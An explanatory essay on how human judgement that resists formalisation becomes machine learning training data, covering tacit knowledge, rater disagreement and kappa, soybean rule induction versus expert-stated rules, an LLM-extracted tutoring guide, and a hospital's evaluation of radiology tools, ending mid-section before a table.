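# Training Machine Learning Systems on Human Judgement That Is Hard to Formalise

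## What soft judgement is and how it becomes training data

For many tasks, machine learning systems learn from records of human judgements, such as which scan shows a tumour or which of two replies reads better. People often make such judgements well without being able to say how. A family doctor will sometimes think, "There's something wrong with this patient but I don't know exactly what." *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* describes a sudden, almost physical alarm, set off by something vague in the patient's story or appearance, and doctors sometimes act on this feeling alone.

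A doctor's gut feeling that a child is seriously ill rests on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Later tests show whether the feeling was right, and the evidence on its accuracy is mixed. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* reports a study in which acting on gut feeling could have caught two of six seriously ill children whom doctors missed, but with 44 false alarms. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found it a weak predictor of serious bacterial infection, especially when junior doctors had it.

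Soft judgement is human assessment that no agreed procedure or measurement can show to be right or wrong. One example is the debate over the Getty Museum's kouros, a marble statue of a young man that the museum bought in 1986. According to Colby College's *Getty Kouros*, art historians thought the statue did not "look right". A geologist found signs of great age on the surface, but later work suggested that potato mould had produced them in a couple of months. Nineteen experts met in 1992 to decide whether the statue was genuine and could not agree, according to Trafficking Culture's *Getty Kouros*. Twenty years later, the museum's website still listed it as "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery". The statue has a true date, even if nobody can establish it, but there may be no such fact about whether a short story is good or a reply is helpful.

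### What a model needs

Training a model by example requires an input, a target and a measure of error. The input is whatever the model receives, such as the pixels of a photograph. The target is the answer the model should give, which is attached to the example as its label. The measure of error expresses the gap between the model's answer and the label as a number, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce that number. A common measure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labelled answer. The error is about 0.36 if that probability is 70%, and about 0.01 if it is 99%.

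None of this is settled for a soft judgement. The art historian walked round the statue and remembered hundreds of others, so a photograph contains much less information than the historian had. "Fresh" and "off" are not points on a scale. The error measure assumes that the label is correct, but the nineteen experts could not agree on the correct label.

So somebody has to choose, and the choices stay in the data. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth (the labels that developers treat as correct, whether or not they are) is a human construction. For example, the makers of a much-used mushroom dataset took their labels from a field guide and put mushrooms of "unknown edibility" in the poisonous class. Users can no longer tell from the data which ones those were. In another example, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain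 reached 74% accuracy. Its developers regrouped the same pixels into five types, trained again and got 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Discussions of tacit knowledge usually start with a remark by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell." His paper *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) explains that we rely on many small clues to perceive a whole while attending to the whole itself. We can recognise a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how, because our attention was on the face rather than the clues. We cannot feel some clues at all, such as the tension in our eye muscles. We can notice others, but focusing on them disrupts the performance, as when a pianist thinks about his fingers and seizes up.

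Knowing the correct rule for a skill may not help someone learn it. To stay upright, a cyclist who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. This rule is useless to someone learning to ride. Polanyi drew a stronger conclusion, that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because even a driving manual is no use until the reader has absorbed it into a skill.

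His writing about teaching bears most directly on machine learning. Medical students struggle for weeks to see the true shapes in a lung X-ray. Their teachers show them cases but cannot explain how to see the shapes, so the students must discover this for themselves, and afterwards they cannot explain it either. Training on labels works in much the same way, because it supplies cases and answers and leaves the learner to find what connects them. This is why labels look attractive where rules have failed.

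The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi made all this more mysterious than it needs to be. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, splits the idea by the reason why the knowledge goes unspoken:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Much of what scientists had to pick up from one another in order to build an early gas laser, the TEA-laser, was like this.
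- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is a matter of what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the understanding that lets a cyclist ride in traffic.

*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's later reply to reviewers, adds the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins holds that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that they will not be able to spell out collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He also points out that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. An expert who says "I can't explain it" therefore cannot tell which kind is involved.

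Even when experts say they cannot explain a judgement, it may be possible to write down a rule for it, as chick sexing shows. Hatcheries need to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that the people who do this claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years and asked him to circle the part that mattered on a set of pictures. In the circled areas, they found that a tiny bump was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. They wrote this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Novices who read it went from 60.5% to 84% correct on 18 pictures, while five professionals averaged 72%. A comparison group without the sheet got slightly worse on its second try.

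The sheet did not make anyone a professional. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and professionals exceed 98% on live birds. Still, a good part of a skill that supposedly took years to learn fitted on a page, and none of the professionals remembered seeing such a diagram in training. The sheet is an example of articulated knowledge, which is what a person or a model has managed to state as rules, criteria or advice. In Collins's terms, much of the sexers' knowledge was probably relational. Their judgement was also not soft, because cutting the bird open shows its sex conclusively.

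Judgement resists formalisation for other reasons too, and they call for different remedies. Sometimes people lack the words, as when they try to describe a friend's face precisely enough for someone else to pick it out of a crowd. Sometimes the answer depends on context that the example omits. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a slur that its targets have reclaimed, where a reader cannot tell whether a message is hateful without knowing who wrote it. A finer vocabulary would not help that reader, who needs more context. Some judgements, like the one about the kouros, have no later outcome to check them against, so nobody can find out which judges to trust. Bodily skill is easier to show than to describe. Finally, a group that sets a standard can change it, and a model trained on the loaves accepted last year will keep applying the old standard.

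### Ways of supplying a judgement

Some training data is elicited judgement, which people gave on request to serve as data. Some is found judgement, such as votes or prize decisions, which people made for their own purposes and developers used later. The table lists the main forms.

| Form | What the person supplies | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | If–then statements | Reasons that others can inspect | Whatever the expert cannot state |
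| Labels | One answer per case | The verdict | Reasons and doubts |
| Ratings | A number on a scale | The strength of the verdict | Reasons; any guarantee that one person's 4 is another's |
| Demonstrations | The act itself | Skill that nobody can describe | The purpose of each move; situations that never came up |
| Comparisons | The better of two | The order | How much better, and whether either is any good |
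| Criteria | A written list, often weighted | The parts of a standard that people can name | Qualities without a name; trade-offs in the particular case |
| Recorded choices | Votes, prizes, purchases | What people do when nobody is asking for data | Why they chose; options they never saw |
| Free text | Comments and explanations | Reasons and context in the person's own words | A ready-made score |

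The people who built expert systems first tried to capture specialists' judgement as rules. The programs ran on what specialists said they did, and extracting the rules became the bottleneck. Developers still rarely collect experts' explanations. *A Survey of Domain Knowledge Elicitation in Applied Machine Learning* (2021) reviewed 28 papers and counted 73 distinct ways developers drew on experts. Eight were ways to collect labels, four to collect rules for labelling, and two to collect experts' reasons for choosing a label.

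*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats several of these forms as choices from a set. A person who compares picks one of two behaviours, a person who rates picks a number for a single behaviour, and a person who demonstrates picks one course of action from all the possible ones. A comparison can therefore carry at most one bit of information, while a demonstration can carry far more. But a demonstration is also much harder to give, and *RLHF-Blender* (2023) notes that people may be unable to give one in some continuous control tasks.

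In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one taught the other by sending free-text messages. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds and descriptions of what was good in 34%. Only 6% contained an instruction, as spelling out the best move was harder than describing what to look for.

The form in which people give a judgement can also change the judgement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement in language data, reports that ratings and pairwise comparisons capture related but distinct judgements, and that finer scales produce more variation. A developer who switches between ratings and comparisons may therefore be measuring something slightly different.

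### Why raters disagree

When several raters (the people who label, score or compare) judge the same item, their answers often differ. Disagreement here means any such difference, whatever the cause. It has at least four causes, which are worth distinguishing.

The simplest cause of disagreement between raters is a slip, where a rater misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button and would withdraw the answer on seeing it again. Slips seem to explain only a minority of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of preferences between chatbot replies. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

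The same person can also answer the same case differently on two days. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time. At that rate, two raters with identical views would still disagree fairly often. This is what people usually mean by noise, or unwanted variation in judgements.

Other items are ambiguous. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" could describe a talking bird or a talking cage. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and analyses 500 pairs of sentences that four raters had labelled according to whether one sentence followed from the other. The odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times higher for ambiguous items. That figure needs some care, because the analysis identified the ambiguous items partly from the pattern of labels.

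Finally, people hold different views. One rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, and neither is mistaken. Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the two answers cannot both be valid.

A single round of labels is not enough to distinguish these causes. Chew and colleagues describe two raters who both think sarcasm is offensive, but one habitually fails to notice it. Their labels look the same as those of raters who disagree about whether sarcasm is offensive. The sentence-pair data could be used to separate some of the causes because the raters had also written down their reasons and, two months later, judged the pooled answers and reasons without knowing whose they were.

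How a developer should handle disagreement in labels depends on its cause. Developers can discard slips and average repeated answers to reduce inconsistency. An ambiguous item needs more context or a soft label, which records a spread of answers such as 60% yes and 40% no. Under the logarithmic error measure, a model trained on that soft label does best by answering "60%", whereas a plain "yes" label would push it towards certainty. When raters hold different views, a majority vote discards the minority view, so some researchers model each rater or group separately instead.

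### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It flatters them when one answer is very common, since two people who say "yes" to nearly everything will agree a lot without looking. Cohen's kappa, as *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) notes, adjusts for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportion of each answer but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

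Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 items, and each says "yes" to half. By chance they would both say "yes" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of items and both say "no" on another 25%, so pₑ = 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now suppose they agree on 84 items, and each says "yes" to 90. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa falls to (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Both say "yes" to 82 items, both say "no" to 2, and they split on the other 16. Kappa is low because each rater says "no" to ten items, but only two of those are the same. If the "no" items are the tumours, 84% agreement is close to worthless as evidence that the raters identify tumours consistently.

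Kappa measures agreement, not correctness, so two raters who share a misconception will score well. A low score does not indicate which of the four causes produced it.

### Who counts as an expert

Labels also depend on who gives them. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) lists the rater's identity as a separate source of problems, covering cases where a label's content is fine but the wrong sort of person supplied it. The paper's remedy is to filter the raters, which presupposes some idea of who the right people are.

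*What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 machine learning papers that refer to experts or non-experts and found that they often lack criteria for expertise. In 51 papers no criteria were stated, and in 29 the reviewers could not infer any. The most common criteria they could identify were profession (31 papers) and qualifications (30), followed by work experience (20). One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The reviewers searched only titles, so they selected papers that feature expertise prominently, where one would expect more care than usual.

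The experts mostly supplied data or explained established processes. Díaz and Smith found only four cases where experts helped decide what the system should predict and how people should use it.

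## Asking experts for their rules or learning from their decisions: soybean disease and maths tutoring

To build an expert system, a knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into if–then rules. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) called this work an art. The knowledge-engineering bottleneck was that the work typically took months, according to Bloomfield's *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, and that specialists left out much of what they knew tacitly, which could matter more than what they included.

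Rule induction is one way to avoid asking experts for their rules. The expert only decides cases, and a program searches for rules that reproduce those decisions. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues took it as known that experts are better at supplying good examples of their decisions than at formalising their knowledge. If so, a program that learns from experts' decisions should do better than one that follows the rules experts state. Two experiments tested this, one on diseased soybean plants around 1980 and the other on maths tutoring in 2026.

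### Soybean diseases in Illinois

Michalski, Davis and colleagues' *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* describes PLANT/ds, a program meant to help growers work out which of 17 common diseases their soybeans had. Its developers, computer scientists and plant pathologists at the University of Illinois, began by choosing 41 descriptors, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. Each descriptor was a question with a fixed list of answers. The developers kept to things a grower could see in the field without a microscope, and they avoided distinctions that would not change a diagnosis. For instance, the condition of the leaves was either "normal" or "abnormal", and other descriptors covered spots and mildew.

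The developers then made two sets of rules. For the first, pathologists described how they make a diagnosis, and the team wrote the descriptions down formally. The rule for powdery mildew has three significant signs:

- the month is August or September;
- the leaves are abnormal;
- mildew is growing on the upper surface of the leaves.

It also has two confirming signs, below-normal rainfall and a temperature that is normal or higher. The program averages the signs within each group, then gives the significant group 80% of the weight and the confirming group 20%. Suppose a plant has abnormal leaves with mildew on the upper surface in August, when rainfall and temperature are both normal. All three significant signs are present, but temperature is the only confirming sign, so the disease scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program ignores any disease that scores below 0.65, names the highest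 scorer as its first choice and lists others within 0.2 of it as alternatives.

For the second set, the team gave a learning program a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. Programs of this family look for combinations of answers that cover every example of one disease and no example of any other. The rule it found for purple seed stain can be met in two ways. The first is a list of eight conditions, including normal plant height, only minor damage and abnormal seeds with a purple discolouration. The second has only three conditions, none of which mentions purple: normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size. A pathologist would be unlikely to describe purple seed stain that way, but the program only had to distinguish it from the other diseases in the data, and presumably few of those affect the seeds but not the leaves.

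The team tried both sets of rules on 340 cases.

| | Rules the experts stated | Rules induced from diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis offered | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' stated rules ranked the right disease first in roughly 244 cases, against roughly 332 for the rules learned from their decisions. But the stated rules nearly always included the right disease in a list of about three. The pathologists had named the relevant signs well enough, and most of the shortfall came from how their rules ranked the candidate diseases.

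Some of that shortfall may have come from how the developers encoded the experts' rules. The 80/20 split and the averaging were both the developers' assumptions, and they picked averaging because it worked best in their trials. Downy mildew grows on the lower surface of the leaf, and according to Michalski and colleagues, if any significant sign is missing, it is "probably not the problem". Yet the plant in the example above, with its mildew on the upper surface, scores 0.79 for downy mildew, because the rule averages seven significant conditions and only one fails. The formula therefore lost something that the experts had put into words. The test compares induced rules with only one encoding of what the experts said, and a better encoding might have narrowed the gap.

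Michalski and Chilausky (1999), in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, a reprint of work from 1980, had already reported an advantage for induced rules over experts' rules in the same kind of soybean diagnosis. Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, cite a still earlier test, from 1976, in which hand-made rules diagnosed 83% of cases correctly and induced rules more than 99%. They regard experts' difficulty in putting their knowledge into words as a regular empirical finding. The article discloses that Michie was a director of the company that developed and sold a rule-induction package.

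### What the soybean test took for granted

Soybean experts had chosen the 41 questions before the learning program processed any cases. In doing so, they had already put a lot of their expertise into words. The program only had to learn how to combine the answers.

Bloomfield thought that enthusiasts for induction passed over this too quickly. His example is a set of points on a graph, each marked "yes" if it lies on the line where X equals Y and "no" otherwise. Anyone who looks at the table sees the rule. The commercial package Expert-Ease was given X and Y as separate attributes. It cut the graph into blocks of "yes" and "no", which fitted the ten examples but would have misjudged many new points. It could not find "X equals Y" because nobody had supplied that comparison as an attribute. Bloomfield also asked why experts who cannot explain their decisions should be any better at choosing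 a set of examples that covers everything they know.

Bratko and Michie replied that no rule, whether induced or written by hand, can go beyond the vocabulary available to it. They added that induction often helps experts notice when an attribute is missing, or when one they believed in is not needed. Both sides seem right. Induction removes the need to state how the signs combine, but someone still has to say what the signs are. For example, Langley and Simon (1995), in *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction*, report that a later program learning to classify faint objects in sky photographs did badly at first. It reached 94% accuracy after the researchers worked with astronomers to identify additional attributes.

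The soybean test also used the plant pathologists' diagnoses as the correct answers, so the 97.6% score measures how often the induced rules agreed with the pathologists. If the pathologists regularly confused two diseases, rules that made the same mistake would have scored well.

The data also had problems. Two researchers deposited a version of the soybean cases in a public archive as the *Large Soybean Database* (1988), and others used it to test learning programs. Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to rework the original analysis from the archived files. Her notes survive in *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992). In 144 of the test cases, the plant was recorded as having a normal stem but also as having fallen over, which counts as a stem abnormality. In another 39, the stem had no cankers, but the file gave a canker colour. Edwards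 could not reproduce the published results even for simple rules.

Edwards wrote to Michalski's group, which sent her a different file, with 50 attributes instead of 35 and exactly 17 cases of each disease. This was clearly not the original either. She compared the two files and worked out that someone had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no" in the column for fallen plants. Correcting this and the smaller contradictions hardly changed her results, and the average rate at which the rules picked up the right disease stayed at about 83%.

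For a disease called phyllosticta leaf spot, the experts' rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or lower. The archived cases fitted the induced rule, and the cases in the second file fitted the experts' rule. She could not tell from the two files whether the pathologists had misdescribed the disease or somebody had recorded the weather wrongly. The published comparison used different data, which George Mason University kept, according to the cover note in Bloedorn and Edwards, so none of this shows that the comparison was wrong. But for anyone working from the archived file, at least one apparent error in the experts' rules may be an error in the file.

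Results from other fields agree with the soybean test, though they are less dramatic. Langley and Simon describe an Italian chemical company where engineers had interviewed an expert to build a program that diagnosed faulty pumps. The engineers later collected 209 sets of pump measurements, had the expert label the faults, and induced new rules that were more accurate and replaced the old ones. The new rules also used causal knowledge taken from the expert, so they were not learned from decisions alone. In medicine, the AQ15 program learned from patients' records and did about as well as doctors. It was 66% accurate at predicting whether breast cancer would return, against 64% for five specialists, and 39% accurate at locating primary tumours, against 42% for four oncologists. The recorded attributes were incomplete in both tasks, and no method of combining them could make up for the missing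 information.

### How interviewers draw out expertise

The soybean pathologists described their methods in general terms. Interviewers have since learned that "how do you do it?" is a poor question, and they have several better ways to ask.

In a think-aloud session, the expert works through a case and says whatever comes to mind while someone records it. This captures steps that the expert would forget to mention afterwards. But it captures only what the expert thinks in words, and talking can disturb a skill the expert normally uses without thinking about it, as with Polanyi's pianist.

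Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what judgements a job requires. One of them, the critical decision method, takes the expert back through a difficult incident from their own experience. The interviewer goes over it repeatedly, asking what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen and what else they considered doing. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* describes the method as very hard to learn and extremely time-consuming. It recommends a simpler one that Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published in 1998 under the name applied cognitive task analysis. This has four stages:

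1. The expert divides the task into a handful of steps and marks the ones that need judgement.
2. For those steps, the interviewer asks for real examples. Was there a time when something jumped out at you that others missed? Has the equipment ever pointed one way and your own judgement the other? After each example comes a question about what a less experienced person would have got wrong.
3. The expert works through a challenging scenario, one event at a time, and explains how they read the situation at each point.
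4. After interviewing several experts, the interviewer puts the answers in a table, which shows both the common themes and the contradictions.

Militello and Hutton taught this to graduate students, who interviewed fire commanders and naval electronic warfare specialists and then revised training courses in both fields. Expert instructors judged the revisions.

All these methods involve asking experts about particular cases. The chick sexer answered such a question when he circled the decisive spot on a set of pictures, and his answer was far more useful than a general account of chick sexing would have been.

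They can still fail in ways that may be hard to see. Bloomfield points out that an interview puts experts in an unfamiliar role, where they reflect on their work in the abstract and perhaps say what the interviewer hopes to hear. Their account may be sensible without describing how they decide. Asking an expert to approve a rule does not solve this, because a rule can look plausible to someone who has never used it. Induced rules may also reproduce an expert's decisions without matching how the expert reaches them.

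Interviews sometimes produce nothing usable. A steelworks at Jesenice in Slovenia cooled its rolling mill with an emulsion of oil and water, and in complicated cases the staff consulted a chemist about how to treat it. The chemist was not always available, so the factory tried to capture his expertise by interviewing him, but according to Langley and Simon this did not succeed. A decision tree induced from examples of his decisions did work for a while.

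### Learning from tutors' replies

Rule induction in the 1980s needed a table of descriptors, but a language model can read the expert's work as it stands and write its guess at the expert's method in plain English. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested how good these guesses are in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

They used an existing collection of 700 online maths lessons with pupils in their first five years of school. Each record has four turns of conversation, ending with a pupil's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply. The researchers who assembled the collection had also asked expert teachers how they would have replied. In one case, a pupil is told that Mike has four cookies and eats three, and answers that Mike has ten left. The novice says it was a good try and awards a point for responding. The expert suggests drawing four cookies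 and erasing the ones Mike eats.

The same earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and condensed what the tutors could articulate into a three-step framework. The tutor first infers the type of error, such as a guess or a careless slip. The tutor then chooses a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question, and finally identifies the intention behind it, such as motivating the pupil or diagnosing the mistake. Each step has a list of options.

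For the rival guidance, Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations, with both the novice and the expert replies, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was already old by 2026. They asked it to extract the thinking process of the expert teachers. It produced eight steps:

1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the pupil's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give a corrective example.
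6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check for understanding.
8. End with praise.

GPT-4o wrote two further versions as controls. It wrote one from its training alone, without seeing any conversations, and the other from the conversations but with a requirement to use exactly three steps, like the framework from the interviews.

In the first study, GPT-4o played the tutor. It used each version of the guidance in turn to reply to mistakes in 122 conversations that it had not seen while writing the guidance. It also scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how useful, how caring and how human it sounded. Compared with replies written without guidance, the interview framework raised the average of the three scores by 0.47 points and the eight-step guidance raised it by 0.72. The difference between the two, about a quarter of a point, was statistically significant. Replies written with the eight steps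 also scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies.

In the second study, Cho and colleagues recruited about 100 online participants per group, none of whom had tutored maths, and gave each group different guidance before asking them to reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies only for usefulness and caring. The table shows how far each group's replies fell short of the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

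| Guidance | Participants analysed | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps, from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, eight steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight-step guidance scored about the same as the experts, and half a point better than novices with the interview framework. The difference from the experts was −0.09, with a margin of error from −0.78 to 0.61, so the result does not establish that these novices were as good. Failing a question about the guidance was one reason participants were dropped. The group without guidance lost one person while the others lost between six and fifteen, so the people who remained in the guided groups may have been a little more careful on average.

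The table complicates the paper's title, because GPT-4o's guidance lost its benefit over the interview framework when it had to fit into three steps, although GPT-4o had read the same conversations. In the first study, too, the two three-step versions did not differ significantly. Cho and colleagues conclude that a fixed structure stops the model from capturing the nuances of expertise. But the layout may explain much of the difference, since eight plain instructions are easier for a beginner to follow than three menus with about ten options each, whoever wrote them. Separating the two explanations would require asking the four interviewed tutors to turn their framework into eight instructions for a beginner, then running the test again.

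### Does the scoring favour the model's guidance?

In the first study, GPT-4o wrote the guidance, wrote the replies and marked them. If it gives higher marks to text worded like its own, the guidance that brings replies closest to that wording will score highest.

To check GPT-4o's scores, Cho and colleagues had Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, rescore the replies from both studies, and found the same pattern. They also asked eight people who had tutored maths to rate 40 replies without knowing where they came from. The tutors' average ratings put the replies in a similar order to GPT-4o's, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be an identical order and 0 no relation. In the second study, people wrote the replies, so GPT-4o was not scoring its own writing.

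This makes it unlikely that the model's preference for its own wording explains the whole result, but another kind of favouritism is possible. The eight-step guidance starts with acknowledging the pupil's effort and ends with praise, and one of the two scores in the second study is for caring. About 60% of replies written with this guidance opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". They scored 0.82 points higher for caring than replies written with the interview framework, where encouragement is one option among many. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The model's guidance therefore did better largely because it requires encouragement, which the scoring rewards directly.

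The human ratings agreed less closely with GPT-4o's on usefulness, which matters more for learning, than on caring. The correlation was only 0.54 for usefulness, compared with 0.79 for caring. Disagreement among the tutors does not seem to explain this, because their averaged ratings were about as reliable for usefulness as for caring. The published checks also do not break down the tutors' ratings by type of guidance, which would have tested the main claim directly. A scorer that ranks good and bad replies sensibly can still be wrong about a difference of a quarter of a point.

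Nobody measured whether a pupil learned anything. The scoring instructions define a useful reply as one that leads the pupil to get similar questions right in future, and GPT-4o had to estimate this from the text. Maths tutoring is only partly a soft judgement, because a later test could show which replies had helped. Without such a test, it is hard to interpret the finding that novices and language models matched or beat experts. The experts may have rushed their replies because they were writing for a dataset. They may also have left out praise because they thought a short correction would help the pupil more.

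Two more comparisons help show whether GPT-4o extracted anything specific from the experts. Cho and colleagues replaced its eight-step guidance with general tips on correcting students, taken from two university web pages. The replies scored about as well overall. The eight-step guidance scored higher on usefulness, by 0.40 points against one set of tips and 0.60 against the other, but one set beat it on caring. The lead on usefulness is the best evidence in the paper that the conversations taught the model something about teaching maths, since the web tips made the replies just as friendly.

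The other comparison repeated the whole first study with newer models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Their guidance also beat the interview framework. But guidance they wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as guidance based on the conversations. These models may have learned enough about teaching in training that they didn't need the experts' replies, at least for this task and this way of scoring. In that case the study tells us more about how well a capable model can write a teaching guide than about what these experts know. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, the interview framework did better, and the model's own guidance gave no improvement.

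### When a model of a judge beats the judge

Replies based on the experts' replies scored higher than the experts' own. Psychologists had found something similar half a century earlier. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients from their scores on a personality questionnaire. A linear model of one clinician multiplies each questionnaire score by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights chosen to imitate that clinician's judgements as closely as possible. The model is fitted without the true diagnoses, yet it can predict them better than the clinician it imitates.

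To see how, split the clinician's judgement J into the part M that the model reproduces and a leftover e. Write Y for the true diagnosis and r for a correlation. Then

r(J, Y) = a × r(M, Y) + √(1 − a²) × r(e, Y)

where a is the correlation between the clinician and the model. Suppose a is 0.8 and the model's correlation with the truth is 0.35. If the leftover is pure inconsistency, such as tiredness or a different mood on a different day, it has no correlation with the truth, and the last term vanishes. The clinician then scores 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, which is worse than the model. The model wins because it applies the clinician's own policy in the same way every time.

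But the leftover might contain real skill. Clinicians may recognise that two scores together mean something that neither means alone, and a model that only adds up weighted scores will miss it. If the leftover has a correlation of 0.2 with the truth, the clinician's figure rises to 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the clinician beats the model. Goldberg found some skill of this kind in the psychologists' judgements. So whether to replace a judge with a model of the judge depends on how much of the leftover is noise.

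Bias, by contrast, remains in M. If a clinician gives one scale too much weight, the model will copy that weight. If all 29 clinicians do so, a model of their average judgement will have the same bias, with even less noise to hide it.

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear models with random weights also outperformed real judges, provided that each score counted in the right direction. Much of the models' success therefore comes from choosing sensible variables, knowing which way each one points, and adding them up consistently. Capturing the judge's particular policy cannot be the main reason. The comparison with clinicians also makes the models look better than they were, since in this kind of research both often predicted poorly. According to *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Paul Meehl had already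 reviewed the evidence in 1954 and found that properly fitted linear models predicted outcomes better than the intuition of trained people.

The soybean test fits Dawes's account fairly well. The pathologists chose the questions and knew which answers pointed to which disease, and the computer combined those answers better than their stated rules did. In the tutoring study, guidance drawn from hundreds of replies would also tend to keep what the experts usually do and drop their lapses. Cho and colleagues found that scores varied less from one conversation to the next for replies written with the model's guidance than for the experts' own replies, as one would expect if the guidance had removed some inconsistency. The parallel is limited, though, because GPT-4o is much more complicated than a weighted sum and added knowledge of its own.

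### What decisions leave out

A system trained only on experts' decisions will learn their shared mistakes along with their skill. American Express in Britain used a formula to accept or reject most credit applicants and passed the borderline 10 to 15% to loan officers. The officers were right at most half the time about which of these applicants would default, so a model that imitated them perfectly would have done no better. Langley and Simon report that a decision tree built from 1,014 past cases got 70% of the borderline applicants right. The company could discover this because it could check predictions against whether loans were repaid. Soft judgements have no such record, so a model that reproduced the experts' mistakes would look successful.

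A model trained on experts' decisions also cannot learn from evidence that nobody wrote down. Cho and colleagues could use only 122 of the 280 tutoring conversations set aside for testing, because the four recorded turns in the others did not show what the maths problem was. The experts who supplied the example replies had never taught these children and worked from the same fragments. Their replies could not reflect what a good tutor learns about a pupil over a term, so no model could learn it from them.

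Decisions also reflect the conditions in which people made them. After interviews with a chemist at the Jesenice steelworks failed, developers used a program to learn a decision tree from examples of his decisions. The tree gave satisfactory advice until the factory changed its emulsion and supplier. The developers tried to correct the tree by hand and failed. They then ran the same program on new examples of the chemist's decisions, but this was not enough because the old attributes did not suit the new emulsion. They got a working system only after they went back to the chemist and worked out with him what to measure.

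## Expert diagnoses as labels: five radiology tools in one hospital

Developers of medical imaging software train neural networks on scans labelled with diagnoses, and rarely ask radiologists for rules. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how a large American hospital evaluated five tools built this way. The researchers spent 11 months of 2019 in the hospital's radiology department, where they sat in on 31 meetings and followed 23 managers, most of whom still read scans daily or weekly.

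All five tools came with high accuracy figures, usually an AUC (area under the curve). A tool gives each scan a score, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool gets 1. As with the soybean rules, a high AUC measured against experts' labels shows only that the tool agrees with those experts.

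The hospital then ran its own pilots, mostly comparing the tools' results with its radiologists' readings. None of the tools met expectations. In the table, the brain tumour figures measure how well two outlines overlap.

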